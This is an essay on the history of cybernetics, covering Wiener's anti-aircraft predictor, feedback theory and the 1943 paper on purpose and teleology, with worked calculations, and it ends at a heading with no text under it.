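# Cybernetics as a general theory of purposeful systems, and why it did not become a lasting discipline

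## What was cybernetics, and what would it have taken to become a discipline?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It grew out of American war research in the early 1940s, when a few mathematicians, engineers and physiologists began to think one theory could cover both a gun tracking an aircraft and a hand reaching for a pencil. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and gave it its first full statement in *Cybernetics* (1948). For about thirty years it had conferences, laboratories and readers well beyond the sciences. But it never became established in American universities, and people who now use its ideas in engineering, computing or family therapy seldom call them cybernetics.

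### The name and the definition

Wiener and his colleagues chose the word in the summer of 1947. Several sciences were then working on control and communication, each with its own terms, and Wiener complained that the field had no common vocabulary and not even a name. Every existing term leaned too far to one side. So the group made a new one from the Greek *kybernētēs*, a steersman. Wiener had two allusions in mind. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had published what Wiener regarded as the first significant paper on feedback in 1868, on the governors of engines, and "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same Greek word. The steering engines of ships were also among the earliest and best-developed feedback machines. (The French physicist André-Marie Ampère had used a form of the word about a century before, for the science of government. Wiener's account of the coinage does not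 mention him.)

Wiener defined cybernetics as the field of "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". Control depends on communication because a system needs information about whatever it controls. Wiener and his wartime partner Julian Bigelow had concluded that control engineers and communication engineers were both fundamentally studying messages. A message, in this sense, is a series of measurable events spread over time, whether a wire, a shaft or a nerve carries it.

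That definition leaves out societies, and Wiener was wary of applying cybernetics to them. He agreed that communication holds a society together and that a society contains feedback, but he declined when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to work on social problems. He declined because his mathematics needed long runs of statistics gathered under nearly constant conditions, which social life does not supply. For example, he argued that figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process describe two different things.

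*The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, from the University of Illinois Archives, sets Wiener's definition beside two later ones. In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described cybernetics as being about ways of behaving, or what a thing does regardless of what it is made of. In 1972 Bateson described it as the study of form and pattern. An engineer could design a steering engine with Wiener's definition in mind, but it is hard to see how one would use Bateson's.

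### Feedback

Feedback is the return of a system's output to its input, so that results affect later action. The standard example is a thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, it increases the flow of fuel to the heater and the room warms up. The warmer air then acts on the thermostat, which reduces the flow once the temperature passes 20.

A heater on a timer has no feedback. It runs from six to eight in the morning whatever the temperature, so if somebody leaves a window open, the room stays cold. A thermostat responds to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, whatever its cause. It can therefore compensate for the open window, within the limits of the heater's power, even if its designer never thought about windows.

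This is negative feedback, which reduces the gap between the present state and a goal state. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the correction, which opposes the departure from the goal. James Watt's governor controlled the speed of a steam engine in the same way. Two weighted balls swing outwards as the shaft turns faster, and rods attached to them close the steam valves. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valves open. Positive feedback enlarges the departure, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

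A servomechanism is a machine that corrects its own position or speed by negative feedback. In a ship's steering engine, the difference between the wheel's angle and the rudder's angle opens the steam valves. As the rudder turns to match the wheel, the difference shrinks and the valves close.

Wiener's algebra for the simplest case shows why engineers like the arrangement. Let X be the command, let the motor multiply whatever enters it by A, and let a fraction λ of the output return to be subtracted from the command. If Y is what enters the motor, then

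Y = X − λAY, and so the output AY = X · A / (1 + λA).

If λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is about 0.99 of the command. If a heavy load then halves the motor's strength, to A = 50, the output falls only to 0.98 of the command, whereas a motor without feedback would lose half its output. In Wiener's words, feedback makes performance "relatively independent of the load".

Delay can make feedback unstable. Suppose a machine passes on its input unchanged but a few seconds late, and its feedback has intensity λ. An error of 1 degree returns after the delay as a correction of −λ, which returns after another delay as λ². With λ = 0.5 the errors run 1, −0.5, 0.25 and die away, but with λ = 1.5 they run 1, −1.5, 2.25 and grow without limit. Wiener derived the general result that a system with a pure delay is stable only up to a feedback intensity of 1. Engineers call these swings "hunting", and he warned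 that a badly designed thermostat could produce them in an ordinary house.

Engineers already knew most of this. Andrew Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that negative feedback and servomechanisms had a long history in engineering. Cybernetics began by generalising them as far as possible, to animals and to people.

### People and dates

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 1930s he joined a monthly dinner at Harvard Medical School where young scientists read papers on method and the other guests criticised them harshly. There he met Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist who became his closest collaborator and to whom he dedicated the book. Bigelow was an engineer who worked with Wiener during the war on predicting the flight of aircraft. In 1946 he became chief engineer of the computer that John von Neumann, a mathematician and a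 founder of game theory, was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to The Independent's obituary of Bigelow, von Neumann appointed him on Wiener's advice.

Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain at the University of Illinois medical school, chaired the conferences where the field took shape. His collaborator Walter Pitts was a young logician who had studied with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and Wiener brought him to MIT in 1943. Ashby and Heinz von Foerster matter more for the later story. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, worked out a general theory of regulation. Von Foerster, a physicist and electrical engineer, edited the conference proceedings and then ran the leading American laboratory in the field.

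The dates below up to 1947 follow Wiener's own account, and most of the later ones come from Umpleby (2008), *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*. Umpleby was himself part of this history, having taken his doctorate at Illinois in 1975 and later become president of the American Society for Cybernetics. The conference dates come from the society's *The Macy Conferences*.

| Year | Event |
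|---|---|
| 1940 | Wiener sends the engineer Vannevar Bush a proposal for an electronic, binary computing machine; he soon turns to anti-aircraft prediction with Bigelow |
| 1942 | Rosenblueth presents the group's ideas at a New York meeting of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation |
| 1943 | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow publish a paper on purpose; McCulloch and Pitts publish a logical model of nerve networks |
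| 1943–44 | Wiener and von Neumann gather engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton (the date is Wiener's) |
| 1946 | The Macy Foundation holds the first of ten conferences, on 8 and 9 March |
| 1947 | Wiener's group coins "cybernetics" |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1949 | At the sixth Macy conference von Foerster proposes the new word as the title of the series |
| 1953 | The Macy conferences end |
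| 1956 | A conference at Dartmouth marks the parting of artificial intelligence from cybernetics |
| 1958 | Von Foerster founds the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois |
| 1961 | An invitation at an Illinois conference leads to Ashby's move from England |
| 1964 | Members of a Washington luncheon club found the American Society for Cybernetics |
| 1974 | Von Foerster introduces "second-order cybernetics", which includes the observer in the system |
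| 1976 | Von Foerster retires |

### Measures of a discipline

Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six marks of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories that organise it, a technical vocabulary, methods of its own, and institutions such as departments and professional associations. He suspects that institutions matter most, because a field cannot continue from one generation to the next without them. A discipline need not have all six marks. He notes that English literature lacks both a unifying method and a stable object but is still accepted as a discipline.

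Björn Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia article on the concept, puts even more weight on organisation. In his reading of the literature, a discipline differs from a topic in having control over degrees, publication channels and jobs. He quotes a definition by Turner which says, in essence, that people with a degree in the subject hold posts from which they award the same degree to others.

We can judge cybernetics by six measures adapted from these accounts. Three concern its content: whether people from different home departments agreed on which problems were open and what would solve them, whether they shared a method that newcomers could learn from worked examples, and whether the field produced results that outsiders needed. Krishnan has no equivalent of the last test, but it is fair because proponents offered cybernetics as a theory for everyone else to use. The other three concern institutions: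 whether the field had university training programs that outlasted their founders, posts for the people trained in them, and journals under its own control.

Hammarfelt cites the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's view that a science may lose its theoretical basis and survive for a while through its institutions, or lose its institutions while its ideas survive elsewhere. Hammarfelt also reports Danziger's account of psychology, in which psychologists took over subjects such as personality and motivation more easily than they could integrate them. This left the discipline fragmented, but it kept its departments. Intellectual disunity alone therefore cannot explain why cybernetics has so few departments.

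Cybernetics produced useful results, at least early on. Wiener reported that by the end of the war many statisticians and communication engineers in the United States and Britain knew the prediction theory he had worked out with Bigelow, and that the government was using it to smooth data. In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he called the field "an existing science" and worried that his ideas had become so familiar that the book might look trite. The spread of these ideas was a success by one measure, but engineers who already had the results had little reason to join the field.

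Part of the membership also shared a method. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it into rhythmic contraction, a condition called clonus. They treated the muscle and its nerves as a servomechanism that had begun to oscillate, and used the engineers' technique to calculate a frequency of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed frequencies ran from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, though the fit is loose and the two men held back publication until they could repeat the work. The experiment shows how the method was meant to use a calculation from one science to get a number in another, but nobody had a comparable calculation for a family or a market.

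Agreement on problems is harder to find. After the Princeton meeting, Wiener was confident that its participants had a substantial common basis of ideas, but Umpleby, looking back over sixty years, writes that "there was never agreement on fundamentals."

Cybernetics had less success in building institutions. In 1947 Wiener and Rosenblueth took a five-year plan to the Rockefeller Foundation, proposing to spend six months of alternate years at each other's institutes. They would use part of the time to devise a course combining mathematics, physics and engineering with biology, psychology and medicine, a problem Wiener called "very difficult". The Biological Computer Laboratory produced graduates, including Umpleby, but the few university programmes in the United States usually closed when their founders retired or died. The American Society for Cybernetics generally had fewer than 400 members.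 It acquired a *Journal of Cybernetics* with help from a National Science Foundation grant, but had a dispute with the publisher in the early 1970s and lost the arbitration. The journal continued without the Society, printing mostly engineering while the field's interests were moving towards biology and the social sciences.

Some of the founders may not have wanted a department. Rosenblueth's ideal, which Wiener shared, was a team of scientists, each a specialist in his own field and well acquainted with his neighbours' fields. Such a team needs existing departments to keep training its members. According to a review of Ronald Kline's history of the subject in *Reviews of Recent Publications* (2019), however, many of the founders hoped to create a universal discipline, and Kline stresses that they failed.

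Historians disagree about whether cybernetics as a whole was a failure. The abstract of *The human face of cybernetics*, an article on von Foerster, calls it a failure "both as a concept and a project". Kline writes of its "rise, fall, and reinvention", a phrase quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS) review of his book, *The Cybernetics Moment*. Pickering thinks the field flourished into the 1960s and has kept changing ever since.

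## What did Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor compute, and why was it abandoned?

Wiener came to study feedback through his work on anti-aircraft guns. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under heavy air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, hoping that Bush could "find some corner of activity" for him. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) begins with this letter and traces cybernetics to the weapon Wiener went on to design. Bush had set up a section for fire control, the aiming of guns, under the mathematician Warren Weaver. That December, the section gave Wiener a contract for a general theory of prediction, and he hired Bigelow as his engineer, according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a doctoral thesis on the history of control engineering.

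### The gunner's problem

An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber. A bomber flying at 300 miles an hour covered about 1.7 miles in that time, so the gunner had to aim ahead of it. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) compared this to shooting ducks in flight.

The simplest method takes the plane's present position and velocity and extends the line. This works if the plane flies perfectly straight and the instruments are perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each position reading is randomly off by about 10 yards. A gunner who gets the velocity from two readings one second apart and extends the line for 20 seconds will typically be wrong by about 290 yards. If he uses readings ten seconds apart, the error falls to about 36 yards. But the plane has more time to turn in ten seconds, and after a turn the line points the wrong way.

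In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to Weaver, Wiener (1942) described first trying circuits that approximated perfect anticipation. He simulated them on Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer at MIT. They followed smooth curves well, but when the track was two straight lines meeting at an angle, they swung far past the corner. The closer a circuit came to perfect anticipation, the more it overshot. Wiener decided that the difficulty was fundamental and likened it to Heisenberg's principle, which forbids exact knowledge of both a particle's position and its speed.

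So a predictor has to balance accuracy when a plane flies straight against steadiness when it turns. The best balance depends on how often planes turn and how inaccurate the readings are, which are both statistical facts.

### The least-squares predictor

Wiener needed a measure of error to minimise. A gunner cares about hits, but a count of hits is a whole number, which calculus handles badly. Wiener therefore chose the mean squared error, the average over time of the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He knew it had faults. It counts a miss of a mile about 300 times as heavily as a miss of 100 yards, although both shells are equally useless.

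He then treated the flight path as a stationary random process, a series whose averages do not depend on when one starts measuring. Because a plane crossing the sky has no fixed average position, in practice he worked with the change in position from one second to the next. The key statistic is the autocorrelation R(k), the average product of the signal at one moment and the signal k steps later. If R(k) is still large at k = 10, the present motion is a good guide to the motion ten steps from now. Wiener admitted that the method needs these averages to stay roughly the same from flight to flight, and that only data could show whether they do.

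Let x be the true signal and y the reading, which is x plus noise. A linear predictor estimates x at m steps ahead as a weighted sum of readings:

x̂(t + m) = w₀y(t) + w₁y(t − 1) + w₂y(t − 2) + …

The problem is to find the weights that make the average of (x(t + m) − x̂(t + m))² as small as possible. Differentiating with respect to each weight and setting the result to zero gives one condition for each reading: the remaining error must have no correlation with that reading. If it did have some, a different weight would remove part of the error. Multiplying out gives the normal equations, one for each unknown weight:

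Σₖ wₖ R_y(j − k) = R_xy(m + j), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

Here R_y is the autocorrelation of the readings, and R_xy(m + j) is the average product of the reading j steps ago and the true value m steps ahead. The calculation uses no other information about the flight.

A small case shows how it works. Let the signal have variance 1 and let its correlation fall by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so that R(0) = 1, R(1) = 0.9 and R(2) = 0.81. The noise is independent from one reading to the next and has variance 0.25, which makes the variance of a reading 1.25. To predict one step ahead from the last two readings, we solve

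1.25w₀ + 0.9w₁ = 0.9
0.9w₀ + 1.25w₁ = 0.81

The weights are about w₀ = 0.53 for the newer reading and w₁ = 0.27 for the older one. The mean squared error is 1 − 0.9w₀ − 0.81w₁, or about 0.31. With only the newest reading, the best weight is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72 and the error is about 0.35.

The older reading helps only because the newer one is noisy. Without noise, the best weights would be 0.9 for the newer reading and 0 for the older, with an error of 0.19. With noise, adding still older readings helps little, since even an infinite past brings the error down only to 0.30. The error depends much more on how far ahead the prediction is. With the same two readings, it is about 0.70 at five steps ahead and 0.99 at twenty, compared with 1 for always guessing the average.

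### The Wiener-Hopf equation and the yellow peril

In continuous time the sum becomes an integral. Let h(s) be the weight on a reading s seconds old and α the lead in seconds. The normal equations turn into the Wiener-Hopf equation:

∫₀^∞ h(s) R_y(τ − s) ds = R_xy(τ + α), for all τ ≥ 0

The weights must make the prediction error uncorrelated with every past reading. The condition τ ≥ 0 applies because the predictor has no readings from the future. Without that condition, one could solve the equation by dividing one frequency spectrum by another. Instead, the solver first finds a circuit that uses only past input and turns the readings into a series whose values at different moments are uncorrelated. The solver can then calculate each weight on the new series separately and discard those that would need future readings. Wiener had already studied a very similar equation with the mathematician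 Eberhard Hopf, and he was pleased that the solution was simple enough to build from ordinary electrical parts.

If α = 0 the same equation gives the best estimate of the present signal hidden in the noise. This is the Wiener filter, and Wiener noticed only afterwards that he had solved this problem too. Radar engineers needed it. The older telephone filters preserved the loudness of each frequency but shifted its timing, which the ear hardly notices. On a radar screen the shift distorts the picture. Minimising the total squared error balances the two kinds of distortion. (Rudolf Kalman later found a form of the filter that does not require constant statistics.)

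The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published a similar theory of prediction before Wiener, in a short paper in the *Comptes Rendus* of the French Academy of Sciences just before the war. Kolmogorov used readings at separate moments, while Wiener used continuous time, and Kolmogorov did not discuss noise filters or circuits. Wiener credited him in the 1942 report, explaining that he had learned of the work when his own was well under way. By 1956 Wiener conceded that all his "really deep ideas" had been in Kolmogorov's work before they were in his own.

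Wiener wrote up the theory under a separate $2,000 contract, which Mindell says was the smallest in fire control. *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series* circulated under restriction from February 1942. Engineers called it the "yellow peril" for its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. It reached the public in 1949, with an appendix by the mathematician Norman Levinson that made the methods much clearer.

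### The simulated pilot

To test the theory, Wiener and Bigelow had people in their laboratory produce irregular motion of the kind a pilot might produce. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall, and an operator chased it with a second spot. The operator's crank controlled the second spot's speed rather than its position, and weights and springs made the crank feel wrong. Wiener described the task as strictly beyond the operator's capacity, so even a careful person traced an irregular curve. One pen recorder drew that curve, and another drew a prediction of it from a circuit tuned to the autocorrelations of earlier runs.

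The predictor worked at short range. Wiener remembered a lead of about half a second. In July 1942 Weaver came to see the apparatus with several colleagues, including the project's supervisor, George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Stibitz tried the controls and later recalled feeling that it had read his mind. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a thesis on the collapse of cybernetics, quotes a diary entry in which Stibitz called the one-second prediction "positively uncanny". Weaver threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. Mindell reports that Weaver also wondered whether the miracle he had seen was useful.

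Nobody yet knew whether real flight resembled the laboratory curves, so at the end of that summer Wiener and Bigelow left to visit military sites. They had no itinerary or authorisations, and Weaver's office began to receive telegrams asking where the two men were.

### Runs 303 and 304

The Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, gave them records of two flights, runs 303 and 304. Wiener took the plane's position at one-second intervals and computed the autocorrelations for run 303. He found a gap in the spectrum at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He attributed the slower movements to the plane and the faster ones to errors by the people tracking it. He used the slow part to calculate weights for predicting the plane's position 20 seconds ahead from the last ten seconds of flight.

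He compared this with a much simpler rule from Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who drew a straight line from an earlier position of the plane through its present one and extended it. Weaver's division noted that one of its own members, Duncan Stewart, had devised the method earlier. If X(t) is the plane's position at time t, and the earlier position is from ten seconds before, the prediction for 20 seconds ahead is 3X(t) − 2X(t − 10). Wiener counted a hit when the prediction fell within 40 yards of the plane.

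On run 303, Wiener's predictions were closer than the memory-point ones 90 times out of 134, but they produced only 43 hits against 41. Much of the difference arose because his method minimized squared error, which gives the most weight to large errors. The straight-line predictions early in the run were very bad, and his method reduced those errors substantially, but not enough to produce hits. To test the predictor on a flight other than the one used to design it, he applied the weights from run 303 to run 304. There the memory-point method scored 53 hits and his scored 48.

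Wiener reported another comparison in a letter to Weaver of 15 January 1943. This time he used his statistics to correct the sideways error of Bode's method, drawing on data from both runs.

| Method | Hits, run 303 | Hits, run 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode, fixed memory point | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Bode, memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Bode with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

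The statistical method lost overall even though Wiener gave it an advantage by scoring it on the same flights its statistics came from. For both leading methods, the hits on run 303 are also about half those in the December report. Wiener did not explain why, so the comparisons within each set of results are more reliable than the totals. The test covered only two flights, and he assumed a constant altitude for both, which turned any climb or descent into a false sideways movement.

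### The end of the project

Wiener recommended against building the machine. In the December report he wrote that his method gave no substantial improvement over the memory-point rule or over existing practice. He attributed this to bad tracking, the use of only ten seconds of past flight, and the pilot's chance to change course while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that course changes mattered most, and the worked example above shows the same effect, with good prediction at one step and almost none at twenty. He expected his mathematics to do better at shorter leads. But the guns that fired at short range were light, rapid-firing weapons with tracer shells. The gunner could see where his fire was going, so an elaborate instrument would add little.

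Bigelow had already told Weaver in November 1942 that the statistical method had no practical application to fire control at that time, and that he doubted Wiener could bring himself to admit it. Two months later Wiener more or less did, writing that a fair test would need tens and probably hundreds of flights, and that any great improvement was too distant to matter in the present war. He wanted the study to continue within the services' long-term programme. The contract ended that month.

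Mindell finds the decision odd, because Wiener's two contracts accounted for less than a third of one per cent of the division's spending and Weaver thought highly of the theory. He wonders whether Wiener's politics, his Jewishness or his disdain for secrecy counted against him, but says the documents do not confirm this. I think the hit counts and Wiener's own letter are enough to explain the decision.

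The guns that went into service used a Bell Laboratories predictor called the M-9, which assumed that the target held a constant altitude. Mindell notes that it worked best against planes flying straight and level, and enemy bombers soon learned to avoid doing so. In the summer of 1944, however, Germany launched the V-1, an automatically controlled flying bomb with no pilot to take evasive action, so the M-9's straight-line assumption suited it better than it suited bombers. Between 17 July and 31 August, guns directed by the M-9 brought down 1,286 V-1s, 34 per cent of the attack. Radar tracking and a new fuse that detonated the shell near its target also contributed to this result.

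Wiener's theory remained in use after his predictor was abandoned, but engineers adopted it unevenly. According to Mindell, the mathematician Ralph Phillips led its use at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, while the neighbouring Servomechanisms Laboratory did not use it for most of the war.

### Galison's reading of the enemy pilot

In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison, a historian of science, restates his argument that the predictor gave Wiener his model of a purposeful system. In his account, the gunner could neither see nor question the pilot, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single black box, a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Wiener then described his own gunner in the same way, extended the description to people in general, and came to think of intention as nothing more than self-correction towards a goal. Galison distinguishes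 this calculating enemy from two others in Allied thinking, the subhuman enemy of racist propaganda and the faceless inhabitants of a bombed city.

Wiener's recollections support much of this. He wrote that radar could eventually replace the human gunner, but that nothing could remove the human element from the enemy's behaviour. To treat the whole system mathematically, he and Bigelow therefore had to describe its human and mechanical parts in the same terms. They chose mechanical terms because they understood machines better than psychology. He thought both pilot and gunner worked by negative feedback.

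Mindell's evidence suggests a different order of events. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, wrote to Weaver that they should study "the human being as a servo", and Weaver's section began to fund such research. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a person tracking a plane as a negative feedback loop of eye, brain, muscle and gear train. Mindell finds no mention of the idea by Wiener before the spring of 1942. Hazen and Ferrell were thinking about their own side's operators, so engineers could reach the idea without imagining an enemy. On this account, Wiener's contribution was to state a common engineering idea more generally and more memorably than anyone else.

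Malapi-Nelson disagrees with Galison on one detail, arguing that the person chasing the spot of light stood for the gunner and the moving spot for the enemy plane. He relies on a 1941 explanation by Bigelow that two biographers of Wiener found in declassified records. Wiener's 1942 report supports Galison here. It describes the apparatus as a way of generating curves "not unlike the track of an airplane", and the curves Wiener set out to predict were the operator's.

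A harder problem for Galison is that the final trials captured little of an enemy pilot's behavior. In the interview, he describes a machine that started with no data and learned the habits of one pilot during one flight. But for runs 303 and 304, Wiener calculated fixed weights in advance and used them for a whole flight. The data also came from practice courses that were meant to be roughly straight. Wiener gave up on the case of deliberate evasive action at high altitude, telling Weaver that the paths were too sharply curved for any useful prediction.

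The mathematics does not represent the pilot as purposeful either. The Wiener filter computes its weights from correlations, and the weights would be the same if gusts of wind had produced those correlations. Galison similarly says that the cause of a plane's rocking made no difference to the prediction. The idea that the pilot pursues a goal by correcting his errors was a separate claim, which Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow defended in their 1943 paper.

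## Can feedback explain purpose?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that a torpedo homing on a ship has a purpose in much the same sense as a man lifting a glass of water to his mouth, and that scientists could study purpose without supposing that the future acts on the present.

Many scientists then avoided teleology, the explanation of behaviour by the end it serves, as when Aristotle said that a man walks about for the sake of his health. Health comes after the walk, so it cannot cause the walk. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called belief in causes of this kind "a species of superstition". According to von Glasersfeld, behaviourist psychologists rejected goals and intentions along with such causes. He thinks this was unnecessary, since a man who jogs for his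 health is acting on a belief he already holds about the effects of jogging.

### The divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished two ways to study an object. The functional method examines its internal structure, and the behaviouristic method, which they chose, examines its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. They defined behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings, and classified it in steps, at each step subdividing only the kind that interested them.

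| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its own output? | Active: a torpedo under power | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo seeking a ship | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Teleological: a hand bringing a glass to the mouth | Non-teleological: a snake striking at a frog |
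| Does the object act on where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running ahead of a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictive behaviour also has different orders. The cat predicts only the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. A boy throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order prediction, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order. The three men suspected that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of the difference between people and other mammals. They had no experiment to support this guess, but it could be tested.

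In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Behaviour was purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to such a condition. They acknowledged that this was vague but defended it by appeal to everyday experience. A man who decides to drink chooses that goal, but not which muscles to contract. They thought physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor regions because this sets off the muscles without setting off a purpose.

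"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that only some machines are purposeful. A clock moves in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, and a gun can be used for a purpose but has none in its own operation. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but a few lines later they described purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog. In his doctoral thesis *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that starts an action from signals that keep correcting it. The snake needs to see the frog only once, while a hand lifting a glass needs information about the glass throughout the movement.

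In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also broke their own rule of studying only inputs and outputs. They classified a snake's strike at a frog as behavior without feedback because a nerve impulse probably has no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the strike is over. That argument relies on the snake's internal workings. To follow their rule, an observer would have to move the frog in mid-strike and see whether the snake followed.

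The same classes applied to machines and organisms, and the three men had found no qualitative difference that would require separate methods of study. They did find large differences in how the two work internally. The fastest nerve fibre carries about 1,000 impulses a second, while an electrical machine of the period could handle a million or more. The eye makes up for its slow nerves with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, whereas a television receiver builds its picture point by point. They admitted that behaviour could be classified in many other ways, and that they had chosen theirs partly because it drew attention to purpose. The classification is therefore not evidence that purpose is a natural category, and its value depends on what one can do with it.

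### Error correction without a future cause

Rosenblueth and colleagues narrowed "teleological" to mean behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's present state and the final state an observer takes as its purpose. Suppose a torpedo's receiver picks up the sound of a ship ten degrees to the left. The difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the sound turns the rudder left, then shrinks as the torpedo comes round. If the ship turns, the difference grows and the rudder moves again.

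Every event in a torpedo's pursuit of a ship has an earlier cause. The collision is not one of these causes, because if the torpedo ran out of fuel halfway, the explanation of everything it had done up to then would be the same. Mentioning the ship is still useful because it lets someone who knows nothing about the torpedo's circuits predict that it will turn whichever way the ship turns. If teleology means behaviour controlled by error, it is compatible with determinism, and its opposite is behaviour that no error controls.

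Later writers often make this point in terms of circular causation. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of his book on behaviour, Cziko credits the 1943 paper with replacing the future cause with present causes that act in a loop. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were more cautious, describing purposefulness as "quite independent of causality" and declining to discuss causation, which they took to run one way. Nahas considers several readings of this odd remark and thinks the most likely is that they assigned causes to the functional study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour. If he is right, the paper only describes a class of behaviour, and explaining that behaviour requires an account of the sensor, the comparison and the motor.

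Gregory Bateson, by contrast, called the paper "a solution to the problem of purpose" in a 1976 interview discussed in Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*. He thought purpose had been a mystery since Aristotle. The paper does solve the problem of timing, but philosophers went on to dispute whether that was the whole problem.

### The hand that overshoots

The paper's strongest scientific suggestion concerned a condition called purpose tremor. Nahas recounts that Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients reaching for something like a pencil go into the widening swings that engineers call hunting. He answered at once that the condition was well known. Doctors often associated it with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but if he carries a glass of water to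 his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets near, and the water spills.

A small calculation shows how a loop can do this. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from a glass, and at each step it moves by k times the remaining distance e. Then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

With k = 1.2, the hand goes 2 centimetres too far, comes back to within 0.4 centimetres of the target, and soon settles. Any k between 0 and 2 eventually brings the hand to the target.

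Now let the hand use a reading of the distance that is one step old:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k·e(t − 1)

The table gives the remaining distance in centimetres, with a minus sign when the hand has gone past the glass. The hand starts at rest, so its first late reading is also 10.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2, current reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
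| k = 0.5, late reading | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| k = 1, late reading | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| k = 1.2, late reading | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

In the last row, the correction first goes wrong at step 2. The hand is already 2 centimetres past the glass, but it acts on the old reading of 10 and moves another 12 centimetres the wrong way, increasing the error it should reduce. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this effect when they wrote that feedback can turn from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

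The limit for k follows from trying a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ. Substituting it into the delayed equation gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers of the same size, √k, and each step multiplies the size of the swings by √k on average. The swings therefore die away only if k is below 1. At k = 1 they repeat for ever, and at k = 1.2 they grow by nearly 10 per cent a step. (When k is positive but no more than ¼, the hand closes in without swinging.)

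Delayed feedback also brings ordinary driving close to instability. *Traffic Dynamics*, a study of cars following one another on a highway, found in experiments that a driver's acceleration was proportional to the difference in speed between his car and the one ahead about 1.5 seconds earlier, with a constant of about 0.37 per second. In theory, a long line of cars becomes unstable when the delay multiplied by this constant exceeds 0.5, and here the product is about 0.56.

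Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested, based on the tremor, that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy was useful here because it gave physiologists something specific to look for, but it was thin evidence. They reported no measurements, and the same swings could come from corrections that are late or too strong, or from a lack of damping. Seeing a patient spill a glass of water does not show which of these is the cause. Wiener later described the paper as setting out a programme of experiments.

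### Taylor's objections and the car

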